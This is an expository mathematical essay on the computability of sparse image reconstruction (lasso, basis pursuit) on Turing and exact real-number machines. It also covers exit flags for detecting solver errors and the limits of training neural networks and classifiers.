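*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) finds a similar limit on training neural networks. For a certain small network design, no algorithm can always approximate the weights that minimise the training error. The paper notes that an algorithm might still approximate the function the best network computes. As with lasso, very different weights may give almost the same error.

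### Networks with a guarantee

Colbrook and colleagues also prove a positive result for networks they call Fast Iterative REstarted NETworks, or FIRENETs. Each group of layers carries out one step of an optimisation method for the square-root lasso, and the method restarts at intervals to speed up convergence. The algorithm that builds the network needs A, accuracy settings and a description of how sparse the images are, but no example images.

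If A satisfies the robust null space property, a FIRENET with a number of layers proportional to n reconstructs the true image with an error of at most a constant times (d + e^-n), where d is a bound on the noise plus the image's distance from being sparse. The term e^-n shrinks quickly as the network gets deeper, so the remaining error comes mainly from the data. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which rules out getting arbitrarily close to the minimiser. The guarantee is about closeness to the true image, and only up to an error proportional to d.

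The condition is realistic for some scanners. Colbrook and colleagues prove that a suitable random choice of Fourier measurements, the type used in MRI, satisfies it with high probability for images that are sparse in a simple wavelet system. In one test, they reconstructed images with 2% noise from 15% of the measurements, and the error fell exponentially with network depth until it reached the expected limit. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), a paper on CT, likewise states that algorithms can compute accurate and stable networks under some conditions but not others.

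### Whether the theorems explain unstable networks

Reconstruction networks make serious mistakes in practice. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a competition run by Facebook and New York University, one network drew a blood vessel that did not exist. In the 2019 challenge, networks missed small abnormalities despite scoring well on standard measures of image quality. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input can also ruin a reconstruction. When Colbrook and colleagues applied such changes to AUTOMAP, a network for MRI, its output became completely deformed. A similar attack on a FIRENET caused errors of at most the same order of magnitude as the change.

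The theorems do not establish that the limits of digital computers cause these failures. Boche and colleagues write that the barrier they found may be unrelated to the instabilities of current networks.

*Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* contains a simpler explanation. Suppose two images differ greatly but produce almost the same measurements, and a network reconstructs both correctly. A tiny change to the measurements can then switch the output from one image to the other. The network can become more stable only by reconstructing at least one of the images less accurately. In one experiment, a network trained with added noise withstood deliberate changes to its input, but it almost entirely erased a small detail of a kind absent from its training images. The trade-off between stability and accuracy does not depend on how the computer stores numbers, so it would also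 exist on an exact machine.

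## Image reconstruction on an exact real-number machine

An exact machine can solve some of the reconstruction problems that no Turing machine can solve. Boche and colleagues published this result in *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (journal version 2025). For lasso, they prove that one BSS program takes any real matrix A of a given size, any measurements y and any λ above 0, and outputs a minimiser. They state the same theorem for basis pursuit, with ε in place of λ, but as stated it is correct only for a single measurement. With two or more, the solution can contain a square root, which a BSS machine cannot output.

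When a problem has several minimisers, the user needs only one. Boche and colleagues therefore call a problem solvable if a machine can compute at least one rule for choosing a minimiser. The impossibility theorem for Turing machines applies to every such rule, so the two results are directly comparable.

### Solving lasso by trying every sign pattern

An elementary search can solve lasso on an exact machine. Each entry of a minimiser is positive, negative or zero, so N unknowns allow 3^N sign patterns, which the program tries in turn.

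Once the program has assumed a pattern, ‖x‖₁ is a sum of terms x_j and −x_j, and the objective is an ordinary quadratic function of the nonzero entries. Let a_j be the jth column of A, and let s_j be 1 if x_j is positive and −1 if it is negative. Setting the derivatives to zero gives one equation for each nonzero entry:

2a_j · (y − Ax) = λs_j

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. These equations are linear in x, so the machine can solve them by Gaussian elimination, which needs only exact arithmetic and tests for zero. It then checks that each nonzero entry has the sign it assumed, and that each entry set to zero satisfies

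|2a_j · (y − Ax)| ≤ λ

This inequality means that moving x_j slightly away from 0 would increase the penalty at least as fast as it improved the fit to the measurements. The objective is convex, so every local minimum is also global, and any x that passes both checks is a minimiser.

The program skips a pattern if its equations do not have a unique solution, which happens when the columns for the nonzero entries are linearly dependent. The search still always succeeds, because some minimiser has independent columns. If a minimiser has dependent columns, its nonzero entries can move along some line without changing Ax. The sum of absolute values must stay constant along this line until an entry reaches 0, because otherwise moving in one direction would take the sum below its minimum. The point where an entry reaches 0 is therefore another minimiser, with fewer nonzero entries. Repeating this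 step leads to a minimiser with independent columns.

In the two-variable example, the pattern with x₁ positive and x₂ zero gives x₁ = 0.9. The remaining check is whether a₂ is at most 1, which an exact machine can confirm even when a₂ is exactly 1.

Each entry of a linear system's solution is a ratio of polynomials in the system's coefficients, so the search never needs a square root. A digital computer could run the same search if λ and the entries of A and y were given as exact fractions.

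### Quantifier elimination

Boche and colleagues use a more general method for both problems, based on semialgebraic sets. These are sets described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, such as the disc x² + y² ≤ 1. Projecting a semialgebraic set onto fewer coordinates gives another semialgebraic set, by the Tarski-Seidenberg theorem. For example, the projection of the disc onto the x-axis is the interval from −1 to 1.

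A point x belongs to this shadow if there is some y with x² + y² ≤ 1. The theorem lets us replace this condition with x² ≤ 1, which does not contain y. Quantifier elimination is the general procedure for removing the phrases "for some" and "for all" from statements about polynomials in real numbers. For example, the statement that ax² + bx + c = 0 for some real x is equivalent to a condition on the coefficients alone: either a ≠ 0 and b² − 4ac ≥ 0, or a = 0 and b ≠ 0, or a = b = c = 0.

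Alfred Tarski found the first algorithm that does this for every such statement. Basu explains in the survey *Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry* that the algorithm removes one variable at a time using Sturm's theorem, a method for counting the real roots of a polynomial. The count depends only on the signs of expressions that the algorithm obtains by repeatedly dividing polynomials with remainder, so it can establish that a polynomial has two real roots without calculating either of them. A BSS machine can carry out all these steps because they use only arithmetic and comparisons.

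Minimisation also fits this framework. A point x minimises f on a set S if x is in S and f(x) ≤ f(z) for all z in S. Removing "for all z" leaves polynomial conditions on x alone. Boche and colleagues convert basis pursuit into this form in three steps:

1. Square both sides of the constraint ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ ε. The result, ‖Ax − y‖₂² ≤ ε², is a polynomial inequality in the entries of x.
2. Write each x_j as w_j − z_j, with w_j and z_j at least 0, and minimise the sum of all the w_j and z_j. If w_j and z_j were both positive, subtracting the smaller from each would lower the sum without changing x_j. So one of them is 0 at the minimum, and their sum is |x_j|.
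3. Apply an algorithm for minimising a polynomial on a semialgebraic set, which they take from a textbook by Basu, Pollack and Roy, and calculate x from its output.

For lasso, the Euclidean length is already squared, so only the last two steps are necessary.

Boche and colleagues add that Turing machines generally cannot eliminate quantifiers, which is true when the machine has only approximations of the coefficients. An ordinary computer can do it if the coefficients are whole numbers, and Basu gives bounds on the size of the numbers involved. Wolfram's *Exact Global Optimization* describes commercial software that already offers exact minimisation by a related method.

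### The square root in basis pursuit

Squaring the constraint removes the square root from the statement of basis pursuit, but not from its solution. Suppose A has the rows (a, 0, 0) and (0, b, 0), with a and b positive, and both measurements are large compared with ε. Then x₃ is 0 in the minimiser, because no measurement depends on it.

Let u = y₁ − ax₁ and v = y₂ − bx₂. The constraint then requires (u, v) to lie in a disc of radius ε, and minimising x₁ + x₂ means making u/a + v/b as large as possible. This happens at the edge of the disc, in the direction (1/a, 1/b), where u = εb/√(a² + b²). Therefore

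x₁ = y₁/a − εb/(a√(a² + b²))

For a = 1, b = 2, ε = 1 and y = (4, 4), the minimiser is about (3.106, 1.776, 0).

No BSS machine can output this x₁ for all a and b. If a machine could output x₁ exactly for every b between 1 and 3, with a, ε and y fixed at these values, it could also calculate √(1 + b²), which equals b/(4 − x₁). On some interval, √(1 + b²) would then equal p/q for two polynomials in b with no common factor, so p² = (1 + b²)q². Since 1 + b² has no real roots, it cannot be factored over the reals, so it must divide p. But then its square divides p², so 1 + b² also divides q, which is impossible because p and q have no common factor. The proof that √2 is irrational uses the same argument. Storing extra constants in the program does not help, because p and q can already have any real coefficients. Adding rows and columns of zeros to A extends the example to every problem size with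 at least two measurements.

The difficulty does not arise with a single measurement. If |y| ≤ ε, the minimiser is 0. If |y| > ε and all the coefficients are 0, no solution exists. Otherwise, one minimiser has a single nonzero entry, of size (|y| − ε)/|a_j|, at a position j where |a_j| is largest. A BSS machine can carry out these steps, but for any fixed ε below 1/4, every Turing machine has an error of at least 1/4 on some single-measurement problem.

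The proof by Boche and colleagues fails in its last step, which assumes that the minimisation algorithm outputs the minimiser as ordinary real numbers. If it did, a BSS machine could compute √t by minimising z subject to z² = t and z ≥ 0. But a BSS machine cannot compute square roots exactly, as Boche and colleagues note in their discussion of complex numbers.

According to Basu, the efficient algorithms in the textbook output a point in encoded form. They give a polynomial in one variable, identify one of its roots by the signs of the polynomial's derivatives there, and express each coordinate as a ratio of polynomials evaluated at that root. For example, √2 is the root of T² − 2 where the derivative, 2T, is positive. Wolfram likewise describes exact minima for problems with parameters as piecewise-algebraic functions, a class that includes square roots.

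For two or more measurements, the theorem needs either a root-extraction operation or an encoded output, and the journal version adds neither. For basis pursuit, a square-root operation is enough. The machine can again search through the sign patterns, and in the typical case each pattern gives the nonzero entries as linear functions of a single unknown μ. Setting ‖Ax − y‖₂ equal to ε then gives a quadratic equation for μ.

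One could also accept an answer within 2^-n of a minimiser. Boche and colleagues mention that allowing approximate computation may avoid the problem with square roots. The machine would use exact comparisons to find the right sign pattern and then approximate the square root by Newton's method. Even under this weaker requirement, it could solve a problem that digital computers cannot, because a Turing machine cannot get arbitrarily close to a minimiser for every input.

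### Complex numbers and the square-root lasso

MRI needs complex numbers because A encodes a Fourier transform. If a BSS machine treats each complex number as a single unit, the only test it can apply is whether the number is zero, and it cannot extract the real part. Boche and colleagues therefore use a real BSS machine and store the real and imaginary parts of each complex number as a pair.

This is still not enough for the original problem. If there is one measurement y with |y| > ε, and a₁ has a larger absolute value than the other coefficients, the minimiser for basis pursuit has x₁ = y(1 − ε/|y|)/a₁. A BSS machine cannot output this for all complex y, because |y| is the square root of the sum of the squares of y's real and imaginary parts.

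One of two changes to the problem that Boche and colleagues suggest is to replace the absolute value of each entry with |real part| + |imaginary part|. The numbers 1 and (1 + i)/√2 both have absolute value 1, but this sum is 1 for the first and √2 for the second. The changed problem therefore favours entries that are purely real or purely imaginary, which may not suit the image. Boche and colleagues concede that people would not typically make this change in practice.

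With the changed norm, complex lasso becomes a real lasso problem with twice as many unknowns and measurements, so the search through sign patterns solves it exactly. Basis pursuit still needs a square root, even with one complex measurement, because a complex measurement counts as two real ones. Boche and colleagues show that a Turing machine cannot solve the changed version of basis pursuit either, for every fixed ε between 0 and 1.

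They also suggest replacing ‖x‖₁ with a polynomial that differs from it by at most γ for all x with Euclidean length below √N·β. The user chooses β and γ in advance. The machine first uses the pseudoinverse to check whether the basis pursuit solutions lie in this region, and stops without an answer if the check fails.

The polynomial's coefficients contain the square roots of the whole numbers from 1 to some k. The machine cannot compute these roots, so the programmer has to store them in it. They are computable numbers in Turing's sense, so storing them does not give the machine the answer to an unsolvable problem. However, a different β or γ may require a new machine. By the paper's formula, k must be above 100 million for just two unknowns with β = 1 and γ = 0.1. As in basis pursuit, the minimisation step also needs either root extraction or an encoded output.

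This approximation weakens the guarantee about the image. A minimiser of the new problem has ‖x‖₁ within 2γ of the lowest possible value, but Boche and colleagues do not bound its distance from a minimiser of the original problem. Nearly optimal answers can be far apart, as the lasso example with two unknowns showed.

They exclude the square-root lasso because its objective contains ‖Ax − y‖₂ without the square. For exact output, this exclusion is justified. If A has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and λ is below 1, the minimiser has

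x₁ = y₁ − λ|y₂|/√(1 − λ²)

whenever the right-hand side is positive. But a machine that could extract the roots of polynomials would not need the exclusion. One could replace ‖Ax − y‖₂ by a new variable r with r ≥ 0 and r² = ‖Ax − y‖₂², which again gives a polynomial to minimise on a semialgebraic set. The same substitution works for the absolute values of complex numbers.

### The number of steps

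None of these theorems guarantees an answer within a practical time. Boche and colleagues state that quantifier elimination takes too much computation for many applications, but that their result depends only on whether an algorithm exists.

For N unknowns, the search through sign patterns can take up to 3^N attempts, which is about 5 × 10^47 when N is 100. For a 256 by 256 pixel image, the number of patterns has more than 31,000 digits.

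Tarski's original algorithm is far slower still. Its number of steps can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2 to the power 2^n. Later algorithms are much better. Bank, Giusti and colleagues (2014), in *Intrinsic complexity estimates in polynomial optimization*, cite a bound for minimising a polynomial of

s^(2n+1) · d^O(n)

steps, where n is the number of variables, s the number of constraints and d the highest degree. The exponent O(n) means at most some fixed multiple of n. Boche and colleagues use the same bound. Their version of basis pursuit has 2N variables and 2N + 1 constraints, so the first factor alone is about 10^54 for ten unknowns.

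These figures are upper limits for particular methods, so they do not prove that every exact method must be slow. Bank and colleagues develop algorithms for which the amount of computation depends on the geometry of the individual problem, and it can be much lower than in the worst case. A hospital with an exact machine would still need a much faster method than the ones in the proof.

### What the solver implies for neural networks

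The solvability theorems concern a program that solves an optimisation problem without trained weights or example images. Boche and colleagues prove separately that a BSS machine can run a neural network if it can compute the network's activation function, the function applied at each unit. This result covers networks that use max(0, x), but not those whose activation function contains an exponential.

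The theorems do not establish the authors' conclusion that idealised analog hardware would in principle allow reliable deep learning for every inverse problem of a given size. As they point out, a correct solver must exist before any training method can always produce a correct network, but its existence does not ensure that the networks engineers train are correct.

A network built from additions, multiplications by fixed weights and max(0, x) is a continuous function of its inputs. The lasso minimiser can jump as A changes, so no network of this type that takes both A and y as inputs can output a minimiser for every problem, even on an exact real-number machine.

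An exact machine could use the solver to check a network's reconstruction of a single scan against a minimiser. For a fixed A and λ and a given network of this type, it could also determine whether the network's output is within a chosen distance c of a lasso minimiser for all y in a bounded range. Quantifier elimination can decide this because the claim is a statement about polynomials and real numbers. A digital computer could decide it too if A, λ, c, the bounds and the network's weights were fractions written out in full. With the known general methods, either machine would need an enormous number of steps. A positive result would show only that the output is close to a minimiser, which may itself differ from the true image.

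## The exact machine with measured inputs

The BSS program for lasso starts with A, y and λ already in memory, correct to infinitely many digits. A machine connected to a scanner would have to get some of these numbers from measurements. *The Extended Smale's 9th Problem* proves that exact machines that receive their input only as approximations face the same barriers as Turing machines.

### The extended model

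In the extended model, a machine has access only to approximations of its true input, which it requests from an oracle. For any whole number k the machine chooses, the oracle returns numbers within 2^-k of the true entries. The machine may make any finite number of requests before it answers, and may base each choice of k on earlier replies. A correct program has to work with every oracle that respects the error bound. A BSS machine still adds, multiplies and compares the numbers in its memory without error.

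Turing machines with an oracle already read real numbers in this way, so the model restricts only the BSS machine. Bastounis and colleagues justify the restriction by noting that many matrices contain irrational numbers, such as cosines, and that ordinary computers round even 1/3, which has no finite binary expansion. They also cite Stephen Smale, one of the inventors of the BSS machine, who wrote in his list of problems for the 21st century: "Models which process approximate inputs and which permit round-off computations are called for." The ninth problem on the list, which gives the paper its title, is whether an algorithm over the real numbers can solve systems of linear inequalities in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

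### Why exact arithmetic does not help

The lasso problem with two unknowns illustrates the proof. Its minimiser jumps from (0.9, 0) to about (0, 0.9) as the coefficient a₂ rises past 1.

If a₂ is exactly 1, the oracle can reply 1 to every request, and the machine must still answer after finitely many requests. Those replies are also valid for values of a₂ slightly above and below 1, so a BSS machine fails on one side of the jump, just as a Turing machine does. Exact comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases because the machine has the same numbers in both.

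Bastounis and colleagues prove their impossibility results for what they call a general algorithm. This is any rule whose output depends on finitely many replies, so the results hold however the machine processes those replies, even if it can take exact square roots.

If the permitted inputs exclude a₂ = 1, a program can always succeed by making requests until a reply rules out 1, but the number of requests has no upper limit because a₂ can be arbitrarily close to 1.

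### How many digits a program can guarantee

The main theorem covers basis pursuit, two forms of lasso and linear programming. A linear program minimises a weighted sum of the unknowns, subject to linear equations and the condition that no unknown is negative. With exact input, a BSS machine can solve any linear program that has a solution, because at least one solution is a corner point, and the machine can find the finitely many corner points by solving linear equations.

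In the extended model, for each of these problems and every whole number K of at least 3, there is a class of inputs for which all of the following hold:

- No program can guarantee K correct digits, meaning an error of at most 10^-K, for every input.
- Some program guarantees K − 1 digits, but the running time of any such program has no upper limit, even for problems of a fixed size.
- Some program guarantees K − 2 digits in polynomial time.

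Colbrook and colleagues found a similar pattern for training neural networks. Their results hold for both Turing machines and BSS machines, even when the inputs are bounded and several standard condition numbers are at most 179.

Random choices help only a little. A program that always halts cannot achieve K digits with probability above 1/2 for every input in the class. If the program may sometimes run forever, the best possible probability is 2/3. In the example with two unknowns, a program can reach 2/3 by choosing one of three strategies with equal probability: answer with only x₁ nonzero, answer with only x₂ nonzero, or make requests until it is clear which coefficient is larger. If the coefficients differ, the third strategy and one of the other two succeed. If they are equal, the third strategy runs forever, but the other two succeed.

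### The accuracy threshold

For basis pursuit, Bastounis and colleagues also locate the barrier under the robust null space property, the condition that prevents very different sparse images from producing nearly the same measurements. Let ε be the deviation that basis pursuit allows between Ax and y, and let ρ and γ be the constants in the property. The threshold for the error in the minimiser lies between

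ε/2 and 16γε/(1 − ρ)

If the user accepts an error above the upper bound, a program can compute the answer in polynomial time. No program on either machine can guarantee an error below ε/2, however long it runs. If ε is 0 and y = Ax for a sufficiently sparse x, an ordinary digital computer can compute the minimiser to any number of digits in polynomial time.

The theorem assumes that γ is above 10 and ρ is above 1/3, so the upper bound is more than 480 times the lower one. With ε = 0.001, for example, no program can guarantee an error below 0.0005, but the theorem guarantees an efficient program only for errors above a bound that is at least 0.24. The theorem does not determine where the threshold lies between the two bounds.

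Many hard combinatorial problems have similar thresholds, but their proofs usually assume that P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture about computing time. The threshold for basis pursuit does not depend on this conjecture, because the machine lacks information rather than time.

### The reply

Boche and colleagues reply that the extended model makes no use of a BSS machine's main strength, storing and processing real numbers without error. In their view, the barriers belong to the inexact-input model "but not necessarily to the power of the computing model". They find it unsurprising that a BSS machine behaves like a Turing machine when it receives only fractions.

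They add that the two machines differ mainly on irrational numbers. This does not explain the lasso example, where the jump occurs at a₂ = 1, which is rational. The outcome there depends on whether the machine receives the number 1 itself or an endless series of approximations to it.

The two results are compatible because they concern different problems. Bastounis and colleagues use the Solvability Complexity Index (SCI) framework, which defines a problem by its permitted inputs, the function to compute, a way to measure error, and the quantities that an algorithm may read. In the problem that Boche and colleagues study on BSS machines, the algorithm may read the exact entries of A and y, whereas in the extended model it may read only approximations of them.

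The index counts how many successive limits an algorithm needs. The lasso example needs no limits when the entries are exact and one when they are approximated. At stage k, a program can put all the weight on x₂ if the kth reply is above 1 + 2^-k, and on x₁ otherwise. Its outputs approach a minimiser for every a₂ near 1, but the user never knows whether the program will later switch from x₁ to x₂.

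Later work on the index also treats the input as part of the problem. *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (2024) attributes its impossibility results to inadequate input, not to limits on the operations an algorithm may use. *Foundational Analysis Of The Solvability Complexity Index* (2026) observes that whether an algorithm exists can depend delicately on the permitted form of input. The remaining disagreement is about which form of input a real device would have.

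### A sensor with an error of 10^-6

Suppose a₁ is exactly 1 and a sensor measures a₂ with an error of up to 10^-6. If the sensor reads 1.001, the true a₂ must be above 1. Either machine can then determine that x₁ is 0 and x₂ is about 0.8992, with an uncertainty of less than 10^-6.

If the sensor reads 1.0000004, the true a₂ lies between 0.9999994 and 1.0000014, so the minimiser could be near (0.9, 0) or (0, 0.9). A BSS machine can compute the exact minimiser for a₂ = 1.0000004, which is close to (0, 0.9). A digital computer can too, because the reading is an ordinary fraction. Neither machine can guarantee that this point is close to the minimiser for the true a₂.

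An analog sensor might deliver its reading as a voltage, which an ideal BSS machine could store exactly. The machine could then compute the exact solution for that voltage, but the voltage could still differ from a₂ by up to 10^-6.

The extended model assumes more precise inputs than this sensor provides, because it allows a machine to request ever better approximations. The program can then eventually resolve every case except a₂ = 1, whereas with the sensor it cannot resolve an interval of values around 1. The objection of Bastounis and colleagues is therefore convincing for measured coefficients. The practical loss may still be small, since choosing the wrong unknown here raises the objective by only about 10^-7.

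### A matrix specified by design

An engineer might specify some inputs exactly instead of measuring them, such as a₁ = √3 and a₂ = 2cos(π/6), which are the same number. An exact machine with both numbers in memory can confirm that they are equal with one comparison, which a program that receives only approximations can never do. So in this case, Boche and colleagues are right that the extended model discards useful information.

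A digital computer can use this information too, if it receives the formulas. It can store each number as the positive root of T² − 3 and determine that they are equal. The entries of a discrete cosine transform are also roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. A digital computer can calculate exactly with such roots, so it can run the search through sign patterns for lasso if λ and the entries of y are also such roots.

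Formulas do not help with every computable number, because a program that generates approximations to a number can encode the halting problem. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) extends the SCI framework to inputs given as such programs, and applies it to linear programming, basis pursuit and lasso.

Even when the matrix is specified, y is still measured, but for lasso the measurement error does not cause a jump. If a₁ and a₂ are both exactly 1 and λ is 0.2, a program can always set x₂ to 0. It then sets x₁ to y − 0.1 if y is above 0.1, to y + 0.1 if y is below −0.1, and to 0 otherwise. An error of 10^-6 in y changes x₁ by at most 10^-6.

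The same holds for any fixed matrix A and fixed λ. All minimisers for a given y have the same Ax and the same ‖x‖₁, and both vary continuously with y. The minimisers are therefore the solutions of a system of linear equations and inequalities in which only the right-hand sides change, so one can choose a minimiser that varies continuously with y. If λ and the entries of A are computable, a digital program exists for that matrix, although some matrices greatly amplify errors in y.

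### Three places where exactness can fail

The examples involve three separate assumptions. The quantity in the world may or may not be a definite real number, the machine may or may not read it exactly, and the arithmetic may or may not be free of error. The theorems make these assumptions:

| Result | Quantity | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSS solver of Boche and colleagues | A definite real number | Exact | Exact |
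| Barriers of Bastounis and colleagues | A definite real number | Any accuracy on request | Exact |
| Turing-machine barriers of Boche and colleagues | A definite computable number | Any accuracy on request | Exact, on fractions |

All three results assume that the quantity has a definite value. This is reasonable for a matrix that an engineer specifies, but less so for the density of tissue in a patient who breathes during a scan. None of the results describes a sensor with a fixed error.

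None of them includes arithmetic errors either. Bastounis, Cucker and Hansen (2023), in *When can you trust feature selection?*, argue that one can often treat a digital computer's accumulated rounding errors as a single small change to the input. For analog hardware, Boche and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to evaluate the effects of noisy computation.

### Programs that never give a wrong answer

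Even with inexact input, a program can avoid ever giving a wrong answer if it is allowed to sometimes give no answer. Bastounis, Cucker and Hansen constructed such a program for feature selection, which scientists use to find out which of many variables help predict an outcome. Here the task is to find which entries of a lasso minimiser are nonzero.

The program's running time depends on a condition number based on the inverse of the distance to the nearest ill-posed input, where arbitrarily small changes can alter the answer. This number is infinite at ill-posed inputs, unlike the condition numbers in the earlier impossibility theorems. When it is finite, the program halts with a correct answer, and the number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of unknowns and the square of the logarithm of the condition number.

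In the example with two unknowns, the condition number near the jump is roughly 1 divided by the difference between the coefficients. The program therefore needs about 20 binary digits for a difference of 10^-6 and about 40 for 10^-12. If the coefficients are equal, it runs forever. Any program must either run forever or give a wrong answer somewhere in an open set of inputs that contains an ill-posed one.

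A user could limit the number of digits and have the program report that the input is too close to a jump if the program reaches that limit without an answer. The program would then always halt and never give a wrong answer. This would also work for the sensor, because the program could answer for a reading of 1.001 and report that 1.0000004 is too close to a jump.

An infinite condition number does not always rule out a guarantee. For basis pursuit with ε = 0, Bastounis and colleagues found inputs whose condition number is infinite but which a digital computer can solve in polynomial time. These inputs are arbitrarily close to problems with several minimisers, but those problems lie outside the permitted class.

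### Detecting a solver's mistakes

A program that declines to answer in doubtful cases is easier to build than one that always detects another solver's mistakes. Many solvers return an exit flag, a code that reports whether they succeeded. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for certain classes of inputs, no program can always determine whether a given solver's answer is correct to K digits. This holds even if the program also receives a close approximation of a correct solution.

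The lasso example suggests why having the correct solution may not be enough to check a solver's answer. Suppose the solver outputs (0.9, 0) and the program is given (0, 0.9) as an approximately correct solution. Both answers are correct if the coefficients are equal, but the solver's answer is wrong if a₂ is slightly larger. The program would have to determine whether the coefficients are equal, which it cannot do from approximations.

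Commercial software makes such mistakes. Bastounis and colleagues gave MATLAB's linear programming solver the problem of minimising x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ = 1, with x₁ and x₂ nonnegative. The solution is (1, 0) for every δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 2^-26, two of the solver's three algorithms had an error of 1.4, which is about the distance from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The exit flag still indicated success. In a similar test by Bastounis, Cucker and Hansen, MATLAB's lasso routine selected the wrong variable when the coefficients differed by 10^-6.

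These failures are consistent with the theorems, but the theorems do not make them unavoidable. MATLAB's number format can store 1 − 2^-26 exactly, so a more careful digital program could have solved the first problem.

The same caution applies to experiments with random matrices, which Bastounis and colleagues present as evidence that non-computability is not rare. They state that for one measurement and coefficients drawn uniformly from an interval, the success rate of a solver called SPGL1 tends to 0 as the number of unknowns, N, grows. The two largest coefficients typically differ by only about 1/N of the interval's length, so a solver with a fixed tolerance eventually cannot distinguish them. But exact ties have probability 0, so a program that kept reading more digits would find the largest coefficient with probability 1.

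Mathematicians have also proved theorems by solving particular cases of problems that no program can solve in general. Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, required checking more than 50,000 linear programs with inexact inputs. Each check had to determine whether some permitted x kept a weighted sum, rounded down to six decimal places, at or below a given limit. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide every question of this form. In every case in Hales's proof, however, some permitted x brought the rounded sum strictly below the limit, which a digital computer could confirm quickly from approximate inputs.

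## Classifiers and the training of neural networks

The barriers for lasso and basis pursuit arise where the solution jumps as the input changes. A classifier assigns each input to one of finitely many classes, so its output jumps wherever two classes meet. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) examines when a Turing machine can compute a classifier and whether an algorithm can find the right neural network from examples.

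### When a Turing machine can compute a classifier

A classifier f assigns every point x of a domain D to a class. For a grey-scale image, x lists the brightness of each pixel, which may be any real number from 0 to 255. Boche and colleagues show that a Turing machine can compute f if and only if every class is semidecidable within D.

If each class has a program that confirms its members, a computer can run these programs in parallel until one succeeds. Conversely, a program that computes f can approximate f(x) to within 1/4, which is enough to identify the class number.

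If D is a single connected region, such as all images with brightness from 0 to 255, this condition fails for every classifier that uses more than one class. Suppose a program correctly classified every point on a line segment whose ends belong to different classes. We could classify the midpoint, keep a half whose ends belong to different classes, and repeat. These segments shrink to a point p, which a machine can approximate to any accuracy. Points of different classes lie arbitrarily close to p, so the program fails near p for the same reason as in the test for zero.

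The difficulty disappears if there is a gap between the classes. If one class contains the numbers between 0 and 1 and the other those between 2 and 3, a program only has to check whether a rough approximation of the input is above 1.5.

The paper also goes too far in stating that f is not computable whenever two classes come arbitrarily close to each other. Suppose the classes are the numbers between 0 and 1 and those between 1 and 2, and 1 is not a permitted input. The distance between the classes is zero, but a program can read fractions until one of them rules out 1, which always happens eventually. The classifier is non-computable only when D contains a point on the boundary.

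### A braking rule

Suppose a car can slow down by at most 8 metres per second every second, and an obstacle is d metres ahead. At a speed of v metres per second, the car needs v²/16 metres to stop. It should therefore brake if v² ≥ 16d and may otherwise continue.

At v = 20 and d = 25, both sides equal 400, so the car should brake. A program that outputs "brake" after reading K fractions for v, all equal to 20, also outputs "brake" for v = 20 − 2^-K, even though the car may then continue. The class "continue" is semidecidable, but the class "brake" is not, because a program cannot confirm from a finite number of fractions that the two sides are equal.

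An engineer would probably accept either answer this close to the boundary. If the program only has to be right when v² and 16d differ by at least 1, it can calculate v² − 16d to within 1/2 and brake if the result is at least 0, and it will always halt.

Boche and colleagues mention a related notion, recursive approximability, in which a program always halts but may be wrong on a set of inputs whose total size is below a chosen limit. They use the stricter definition because it lets a user trust every answer the program gives.

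### Detecting errors

When a program cannot always be right, an exit flag could report whether each answer is correct. For a program g that approximates f, the flag should output 1 if g(x) is within ε of f(x), and 0 otherwise. The flag is then a classifier with two classes, so on a connected domain a Turing machine can compute it only if g succeeds everywhere or fails everywhere.

Sometimes there is a one-sided flag, which confirms successes but may run forever on failures. In one of the paper's examples, f(x) is the sign of x, taken here as −1 for x < 0 and 1 for x ≥ 0, and g(x) = (2/π)·arctan x. The error is below 0.1 when |x| exceeds about 6.31, and a program can confirm this from approximations.

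Boche and colleagues relate their result to a question from robotics about autonomous systems: "Do they know when they don't know?" They conclude that a self-driving car cannot be guaranteed to ask for human help when computability limits its performance. They add that it is unclear how much non-computability affects performance in practice.

The theorem only rules out a flag that never raises a false alarm, so it does not support this conclusion about the car. The braking program could request help whenever its estimate of v² − 16d, accurate to within 1/2, lies between −1/2 and 1/2. It would then never give a wrong answer, but it would sometimes request help unnecessarily. The feature-selection program that reports when an input is too close to a jump works the same way.

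The flag can also be non-computable when f is easy to compute, although the paper states otherwise. Let f(x) = x, and let g always output 0. The error is then |x|, which a machine can calculate to any accuracy. But the flag has to switch from 1 to 0 exactly at ε, so no Turing machine can compute it. The sharp threshold causes the difficulty here, and a flag with some tolerance would avoid it.

### Training when a correct network exists

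The boundary problem arises in the last step of a classifier, which turns a neural network's numerical outputs into a class. The network itself avoids the problem if its activation functions are continuous, because it then computes a continuous function. Boche and colleagues therefore ask whether an algorithm can recover a network from samples of its inputs and outputs, given that a correct network exists.

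They state that no algorithm can do this in general. Their theorem covers all common activation functions and any architecture with at least two layers and at least three units in the first. For every training program, every number of samples n and every distance ε, there is a network on which the program fails. Given any n samples of this network, the program returns weights that differ by more than ε from those of every network that has the same architecture and computes the same function as the original.

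A network with one input between 0 and 1 and three units of the type max(0, x) illustrates the difficulty. It can produce a narrow spike that rises from 0 to 1/k with slope k, falls back to 0 with slope −k, and is 0 everywhere else. If no weight exceeds W in absolute value, the slope is at most 3W², so some weight must have an absolute value of at least √(k/3). For k = 1,000,000, the spike's height is only one millionth, but at least one weight is above 577 in absolute value.

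All samples from such networks have inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. A training program that accepts any real numbers is a continuous function of its samples, and a continuous function is bounded on a closed, bounded set. The program's weights therefore never exceed some number M on these samples. A spike with k above 3(M + ε)² needs a weight greater than M + ε, so the program misses it by more than ε whatever samples it receives.

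The paper's proof, which concerns programs restricted to computable numbers, has a gap. It compares two networks on the same sample points, although the theorem allows each network its own set.

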